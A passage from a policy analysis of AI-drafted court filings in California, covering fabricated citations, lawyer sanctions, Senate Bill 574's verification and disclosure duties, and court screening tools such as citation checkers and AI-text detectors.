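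Bad advice from AI can also hinder settlement talks. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told MIT Technology Review that people often arrive with inflated valuations from ChatGPT. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard had to explain why the figure was wrong before suggesting a lower one. A plaintiff who holds out for such a sum may turn down a fair offer and end up with nothing.

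Other judges have lost patience with AI-drafted filings. TechSpot reports that Patrick Schiltz, chief judge of Minnesota's federal district court, ordered that any further filings in one matter be "shredded without any additional notice". *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida appeals judges criticized a family lawyer for using AI to generate "frivolous, scattershot arguments". The Florida case shows that licensed lawyers can also cause the problem Ho describes.

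Amr Abouelmagd, who had no lawyer, used ChatGPT to help write his papers in an international custody dispute with his ex-wife. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court issued an order in his favor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). His ex-wife had no lawyer either, and he had advice from friends and court clerks, so the case is weak evidence of how a chatbot user would do against a law firm.

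### What opponents report

Some of the most detailed complaints about cost come from lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and handle foreclosures. They describe a wave of self-represented suits with fabricated citations and debunked arguments (Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*). Jonathan Kolodziej, one of these lawyers, says it began in 2024. In what he calls an extreme example, his side gets a 25-page response within 20 minutes of filing a motion (Bradley, 2026, *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits*).

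A defendant cannot safely ignore even a weak response of this kind. A lawyer has to read all 25 pages, check the citations and perhaps draft a reply, and a judge then has to rule. Baker Donelson, a law firm that advises lenders, warns that borrowers can use AI to file repeated motions that delay a foreclosure even if they all fail. A homeowner may value a few more months in the house more than winning the motion.

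A lawyer told Futurism that in another case, a couple had sent five to 12 filings a day, all making much the same demands. The couple also filed AI-generated complaints with the bar against individual lawyers. When one firm asked to see their prompts, they refused and said they were building a "proprietary" AI framework.

The law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for time spent looking up fake citations and answering one self-represented litigant in a dispute over single-character website names such as "a.com", according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. This figure is only a request, and the firm's hourly rates are likely to be well above those of a typical lawyer in a county court.

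Some companies want AI developers to bear part of the cost. Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped a woman reopen a settled case and flood the court with frivolous papers. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practice law. The case was still pending in June, according to MIT Technology Review.

These accounts are good evidence that AI can make a determined opponent much more expensive to fight, but not of how often this happens. The lawyers represent the companies being sued, and reporters are more likely to hear about a couple who file a dozen papers a day than about a tenant whose chatbot-drafted complaint led to a quick settlement.

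### How courts might respond

According to Shah and Levy, federal courts cannot hire more judges when filings rise because Congress sets the number of judgeships, which has grown only modestly since 1990. Current guidance also bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or sending simple cases to magistrate judges and specialized screening procedures. They also worry about government agencies, which are the defendants in many of the growing categories of cases. The agencies' cost of responding has not fallen along with the plaintiffs' cost of filing.

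*The New Pro Se* recommends staff training and better screening of new cases instead of a ban on AI, which would be hard to enforce and would hurt people with good claims. The paper also notes that more filings can produce more successes even if the success rate stays the same. If 5% of 1,000 plaintiffs win, 50 people obtain a remedy. If AI doubles the number of plaintiffs and the rate holds, 100 people obtain one, but the court also has 950 more unsuccessful cases to decide.

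Courts could instead reduce filings by making it harder to sue. Arbel (2025) argues that judges and legislatures have often reacted to rising caseloads by tightening procedural rules and sometimes by narrowing the underlying rights. A stricter standard for complaints would apply to every plaintiff, including those who wrote theirs without AI. Narrower rights might leave people who could finally afford to sue with less to claim.

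## California's rules for AI-drafted filings

No public response to the Stanford study from the Santa Clara or San Francisco superior court had surfaced by early December 2026, so the rules in force when the study came out on 19 November still apply. The biggest change is Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September and which will bind California's lawyers from 1 January 2027.

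| Rule | Whom it binds | Status on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Civil Procedure, section 128.7 | Everyone who signs a filing | In force since the 1990s |
| Rule of Court 10.430 | Courts, in their own use of AI | In force since September 2025 |
| San Mateo County's AI policy | Everyone who files there | Issued March 2025 |
| State Bar guidance on AI | Lawyers, as advice | Updated May 2026 |
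| State Bar changes to conduct rules | Lawyers | Proposed |
| Senate Bill 574 | Lawyers and arbitrators | Signed, not yet in force |

Most of these rules apply to lawyers or the courts. People without lawyers, whose complaints are the most likely to show signs of AI, are mainly subject to a general rule about signatures that is much older than ChatGPT.

### What a signature certifies

Section 128.7 requires a signature on every complaint, motion and similar paper. A lawyer signs for a client, and a person without a lawyer signs for themselves. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the section, including the changes that start in January. By filing the paper, the signer certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry:

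- the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing the law
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after investigation
- its denials of the other side's facts have a reasonable basis

These rules don't mention AI, but a plaintiff who signs a chatbot's draft is as responsible for it as if she had written it herself. If the chatbot falsely added that her landlord admitted fault, she has certified a false claim.

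The section applies less clearly to invented citations because, as of 2026, it has no rule specifically about citations. Suppose a tenant correctly argues that a landlord must return a deposit but cites a case that does not exist. Existing law supports the argument, so the tenant could say that all four statements were true. A judge might well reply that a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the fake case.

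The section also gives people time to fix mistakes. An opponent who wants a penalty must serve the motion on the filer and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. A judge can also start the process by ordering the filer to explain, and the same 21 days apply. A penalty can be no greater than needed to deter a repeat. It can be a fine, an instruction or, if the opponent asked for it, payment of the opponent's legal costs.

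This is fairly lenient toward a self-represented litigant who made an honest mistake, because she can delete the fake case and pay nothing under this section. But once she deletes it, her opponent, who may have spent hours finding the fake, cannot use the section to recover the cost.

### The courts' own use of AI, and local policies

Rule 10.430 covers courts' own use of generative AI. A report to the Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes policy for the state's courts, proposed the rule in July 2025 along with Standard 10.80, which covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. The rule took effect that September. Courts that let their judges and staff use generative AI had until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy on it. Most of the state's 58 superior courts decided to allow generative AI, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026).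 Under Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, a notice disclosing AI use should explain how the court used AI and name the system.

Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use* (2025) notes that the rule does not bind litigants. The law firm still advises lawyers to consider disclosing their own AI use, because judges who work under such policies may come to expect it.

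Each superior court can add local rules. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Local Rules of Court* (2026) state that these supplement the statewide rules, which prevail if the two conflict. San Francisco Superior Court's *Local Rules of Court* (2026) state that people without lawyers also face penalties for breaking the local rules. Neither court has a known local rule or standing order on AI in litigants' filings, though an individual judge may have one.

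San Mateo County, which lies between Santa Clara and San Francisco, does have a policy. Its Superior Court's *Court Policy on the Use of Generative AI* applies to everyone who submits documents, with or without a lawyer. The court issued the policy on 18 March 2025 and warned that AI-generated material may be inaccurate, incomplete or irrelevant, according to Legal Professionals Inc.'s *New Policy in San Mateo County Superior Court* (2025). People who sue in San Jose or San Francisco may never see such an official warning.

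### Lawyers before and after Senate Bill 574

The State Bar, which licenses and disciplines California's lawyers, updated its advisory guidance on AI in May 2026. It tells lawyers to review every AI output, including citations, before it reaches a court, and not to let AI agents file papers without meaningful supervision. A State Bar committee has also proposed adding AI to the official comments on six rules of professional conduct, after the California Supreme Court asked the bar to consider it. The details come from ComplexDiscovery's August 2026 analysis, *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. The court would have to adopt any such change before it took effect. *Commit or Abstain?*, which covers events up to October, still describes the duty to verify citations as a proposal.

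The legislature moved faster. Senator Thomas Umberg's bill began in February 2025 as a housing measure and gained its AI provisions only in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574* (2026), cited "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on AI. Umberg told the committee that he had seen a citation to a section of California law that doesn't exist. Both houses approved the final text on 31 August with no votes against it.

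From January, a California lawyer must not:

- delegate the practice of law to generative AI
- enter confidential or personal information into an AI system that unauthorized people can access

A lawyer who uses AI must also take reasonable steps to verify and correct its output, and must disclose its use to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". The law does not say what form this disclosure should take.

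A separate change to section 128.7 bars filings from containing any citation, whatever its source, that a lawyer responsible for submitting the filing has not personally verified. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports the law firm Holland & Knight's point that the duty covers citations from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief as well as from AI. The firm says the duty applies to every citation in a California court filing, which slightly overstates its scope, because section 128.7 does not apply to discovery papers.

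The duty could make lawyers more expensive. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel argued in May that the responsible lawyer could no longer leave the checking to junior staff. Checking 20 citations at ten minutes each would take more than three hours of a senior lawyer's time. The firm's *SB 574 Advances* reports that legislators later softened the wording from "personally read and verified" to "personally verified". A lawyer might now argue that it is enough to confirm that a case exists and verify its key passage, without reading the whole decision.

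The ban on delegation has drawn the sharpest criticism. In Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026), Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer, asks what "delegate" means. He argues that other rules let lawyers delegate work if they supervise it, whereas this one forbids any delegation to AI. California courts have also never settled what counts as practicing law, so the ban could reach research and drafting. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a narrower ban, on "fully handing over" core legal work, but the statute does not include the word "fully".

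The narrower reading is still probably right. The next paragraph of the statute sets conditions for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", and those conditions would be pointless if all such use were forbidden. A lawyer who reworks a chatbot's draft complaint before filing it should be safe, but one who files the draft unread probably would not be.

Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology has called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* partly agrees but argues that a statute is uniform and easier to enforce, while court rules and ethics opinions vary from place to place. Stacy's point is fair on accuracy and confidentiality but weaker on disclosure, which no statewide rule required before.

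The new law also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Section 128.7 has long protected clients from fines when their lawyers make unfounded legal arguments. It does this by referring to "paragraph (2)" of an earlier passage, but the legislature renumbered that passage, and paragraph (2) is now the citation rule. Read literally, the section now protects clients from fines over unverified citations but no longer from fines over unfounded arguments. ComplexDiscovery pointed this out before the final vote, but the wording remained in the final law.

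The citation rule applies only to lawyers, so a self-represented plaintiff who files unchecked citations in 2027 will still be subject only to the older certification. The law therefore doesn't directly address self-represented plaintiffs, the group with the 72% rate in Santa Clara. But lawyers probably file most of the county's AI-assisted complaints, so the law should still cover most of them.

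### Penalties in practice

In 2025, California's Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* over a brief whose quotations were nearly all fabricated. The opposing lawyers had missed the fake citations. Legislators used the decision as one of their models for Senate Bill 574.

A Los Angeles case ended in a much lighter penalty. Lawyers for a former homeowner found that one of State Farm's lawyers had filed several motions with nonexistent cases and made-up quotes. The insurer's defense lawyers admitted that AI had generated the fake cases, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). The judge ordered a payment of $999.99, which is one cent below the level at which the State Bar must be notified, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. The judge almost certainly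 chose that figure to punish the lawyer without starting a disciplinary file.

Yvonne Campos, a superior court judge in San Diego, told a Stanford conference in April 2026 that she had never sanctioned a lawyer, "although I could have a number of times". Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026) quotes her as explaining that a lawyer she punished could complain about her, with or without merit, to the state commission that disciplines judges, and that she didn't want the trouble. Her docket can reach 130 cases in a day. If other judges think the same way, many fake citations never lead to a ruling and won't appear in the public lists of hallucination cases.

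Saxena reports that in March 2026, in *Campos v. Munoz*, an appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. This is a common way for a fake case to enter a court's decision. The winning side often drafts the order for the judge to sign, and a busy judge may assume that someone has already read the cases.

The harshest outcome in these California examples fell on people without a lawyer. In Alameda County, a judge dismissed a case after the self-represented plaintiffs repeatedly submitted, as genuine testimony, a video of someone reciting an unavailable witness's words. The dismissal shows that lacking a lawyer is no defense and that a litigant can lose far more than $999.99. It isn't evidence that courts treat self-represented litigants more severely than lawyers, because presenting false evidence is more serious than failing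 to check a citation.

### Should filers have to disclose AI use?

According to Focal News, Ho thinks it is too late to keep AI out of court filings, although some judges would like both lawyers and the public to stop using it. If a ban is unrealistic, disclosure is the mildest alternative. The filer adds one sentence, and the judge can see which papers may need closer reading.

Some courts already require everyone who files to disclose AI drafting. Shawnee County Courts' *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a local rule in Kansas, covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants. If AI drafted any part of a filing, the filer must disclose that on the first page and certify that they checked the AI material against printed case reports, a legal database or another reliable source.

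Judges would learn little from a notice of AI use once such use is common. If everyone in Santa Clara complied with a rule requiring one and the Stanford study's rates were right, about a third of lawyers' complaints and nearly three-quarters of self-represented litigants' complaints would carry a notice. Most of those complaints would contain nothing false, and judges could not read them all more closely. Plaintiffs who feared that a notice would make a judge think less of their case would also have a reason to leave it out.

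Supporters can reply that the certification matters more than the notice because it makes the filer stop and check. That is persuasive, but a court could require the certification alone. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas is considering a rule that would require anyone who signs a filing to certify that its citations, quotations and descriptions of decisions are not fabricated. Such a rule would cover fabrications by both chatbots and people, and nobody would have to decide whether a grammar checker counts as generative AI.

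California's disclosure duty may be more useful to researchers than to judges. From January 2027, lawyers' AI-drafted filings should carry labels, which the Stanford team could compare with its detector scores. Lawyers who heavily edit AI drafts would also have to disclose, even though a detector may miss their complaints. The labels would be imperfect because some lawyers will forget them and others may add them to every filing to be safe.

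### Automatic citation checks

A program can extract the citations from a filing, look each one up and report any that seem wrong. The court could run this program when the filing arrives, before an opponent or a judge spends time on the document.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton used a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test how well this works. They planted five kinds of citation error in 1,300 excerpts, most of them from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web, it found 82.8% of the errors, almost 20 percentage points more than without searching.

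| Type of error | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is wrong | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and current models probably do better on the middle rows. A better model would not improve the last row much, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A court with a subscription to a commercial database could solve that problem immediately.

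These figures show how many errors the program found, not how often it objected to a correct citation. *Commit or Abstain?* gives some idea of how hard the subtler judgments are. It tested ten models on choosing the holding, or legal ruling, for which a court had cited a case. In 1,670 passages, the right holding was not among the options, so the correct answer was "none of these". The models still picked a holding in 30% to 86% of those passages. The most cautious model also answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was listed. A program that checks whether a case supports an argument will therefore accept some cases that don't support it and reject some that do.

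Of 2,203 court matters on one public tracker, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. A tool that checked only whether cases exist would miss those errors. Many complaints cite few or no decisions, so a court would learn more by checking the briefs and motions that follow.

Despite these limits, citation checks suit individual filings, because a person can confirm every result. Suppose a program checks 2,000 citations, of which 20 are fake. It flags all 20, but also 2% of the real ones, about 40. A clerk looks up the 60 flagged citations in a commercial database, clears the 40 real ones and confirms that the other 20 are fake. The clerk spends a few extra hours because of the program's errors, but the filers aren't affected by them.

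A check at the filing counter could shut people out. If a clerk rejects a complaint over one bad citation, the plaintiff might miss the deadline to sue. The court can avoid this by accepting the document and sending a warning, which would fit with the 21 days that section 128.7 already allows for corrections. Someone without a lawyer would then learn about a fake case from the court before an opponent demanded a penalty.

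### Detector screening

Unlike a citation check, an AI-text detector can score a complaint that cites no cases. A court could score every new filing in seconds and assign those with the highest scores to its most experienced staff.

A clerk can check a doubtful citation by opening volume 925 to page 1339 and seeing whether the case is there, but has no similar way to check a detector's score of 0.8. A second detector may make the same mistakes as the first, and Stanford HAI found that changing the settings alone could move the flagged share from 10% to 98%. Even a fairly good detector may be wrong about one flagged complaint in ten. The people it wrongly flags might include plaintiffs who learned English as adults, a group on which older detectors performed badly.

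Even a correct flag for AI writing would not prove much. Section 128.7 requires a filing's claims to have support, and a self-represented litigant in Santa Clara breaks no known rule by using a chatbot, though a fake citation is wrong whoever wrote it. A judge who penalized someone because of a detector's score would be relying on uncertain evidence of something the rules allow.

Using scores only to choose filings for a citation check would be harmless but unnecessary, because the check takes little enough effort that the court could run it on every filing.

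The rules change slightly for lawyers in January, when failing to disclose AI use will itself be a violation. An opponent may then run a detector on a brief with no disclosure and complain to the court. A judge could reasonably ask the lawyer for an explanation, and perhaps earlier drafts, but should not treat the detector's score as proof.

### Forms, self-help and free case law

Courts could also help people write better complaints, since penalties come after the damage is done and a warning at filing comes fairly late. A form with plain questions about dates, payments and promises draws out the facts a claim needs and leaves less room for a chatbot to add legal arguments that the plaintiff can't judge.

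Liu and colleagues want courts to update their instructions for people without lawyers. They cite New Jersey's December 2024 guide, which did not mention AI. They propose adding an explanation of hallucinations, the possible penalties for fake citations, and an easy way to check citations. This would cost very little, and San Mateo's policy already does a small part of it.

Telling people to check citations achieves little if they can't see the cases, and many American decisions are available only in paid databases. Canada has a free service, CanLII, that covers every Canadian jurisdiction, so courts there can reasonably expect a person without a lawyer to confirm that a case exists. A California court has less justification for penalizing someone who doesn't, at least when the case would be missing from free archives even if it were real.

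Courts could go further and provide their own chatbots. Florida has one that guides self-represented litigants through filing in several languages, according to Erica Yew, who was a Santa Clara superior court judge until January 2026. Stanford HAI reports that Engstrom describes two ways for a court to get such tools. It can build them, but few courts have the technical staff. It can also let private companies provide them, but they face restrictions on who, or what, may provide legal services.

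A court's own chatbot could also be wrong, and a tenant may take its answer as the court's word and miss a deadline. But without it, most of these people would turn to a commercial chatbot that can make the same mistake, not to a lawyer. A court can limit its tool to deadlines, forms and fees, where staff can write and test the answers in advance.

Yew expects invented citations to become less of a problem as AI tools become more specialized. That may be true for people who can pay for specialized tools, but self-represented litigants mostly use general chatbots, so the free versions of those chatbots would have to improve too.

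### AI tools for judges

Courts may need AI to help read filings if AI lets people write more. The Los Angeles Superior Court has signed a pilot agreement with Learned Hand, which makes AI software for judges, the Daily Journal reports. KOTA Radio's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI*, which reads like a press release, describes a Los Angeles pilot that began in March 2026 and is probably the same one. The software in that pilot summarizes the filings in civil cases and drafts tentative rulings, which tell the parties in advance how the judge is inclined to decide.

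Better evidence comes from the separate tool that Engstrom's team built for checking default judgments. Worledge and colleagues compared reviewers with and without AI help. The largest gains were on legal requirements that involve searching through many documents, where the AI cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the assistant cites the page where it found each fact, so the reviewer can check it.

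Using AI to draft a ruling is riskier. A tentative ruling in California appears the day before the hearing and becomes final unless a party asks to argue against it. A self-represented litigant may not know to ask, so a flaw the judge missed in an AI draft could decide the case. *Campos v. Munoz* suggests that missing such a flaw is a real possibility.

One argument for formal pilots is that judges already use AI, often with less protection than a pilot would give them. Judge Campos surveyed her San Diego colleagues about their use of it. Only 10% to 12% responded, but some said they used Gemini or ChatGPT for quick legal research because a specialized legal tool took ten minutes to answer. Others had Claude check the arithmetic in child support orders. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could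 try out the leading models. A court could then find a tool's weaknesses by testing it on old cases before relying on it in new ones.

California has not settled how much litigants should know about AI use in court rulings. An earlier version of Senate Bill 574 would have made judges disclose whether anyone had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. The Assembly removed that clause and instead told the Judicial Council to review Standard 10.80 in public, but set no deadline. From January, lawyers must tell the judge about AI in a brief, but the new law does not require disclosure of AI use in rulings.
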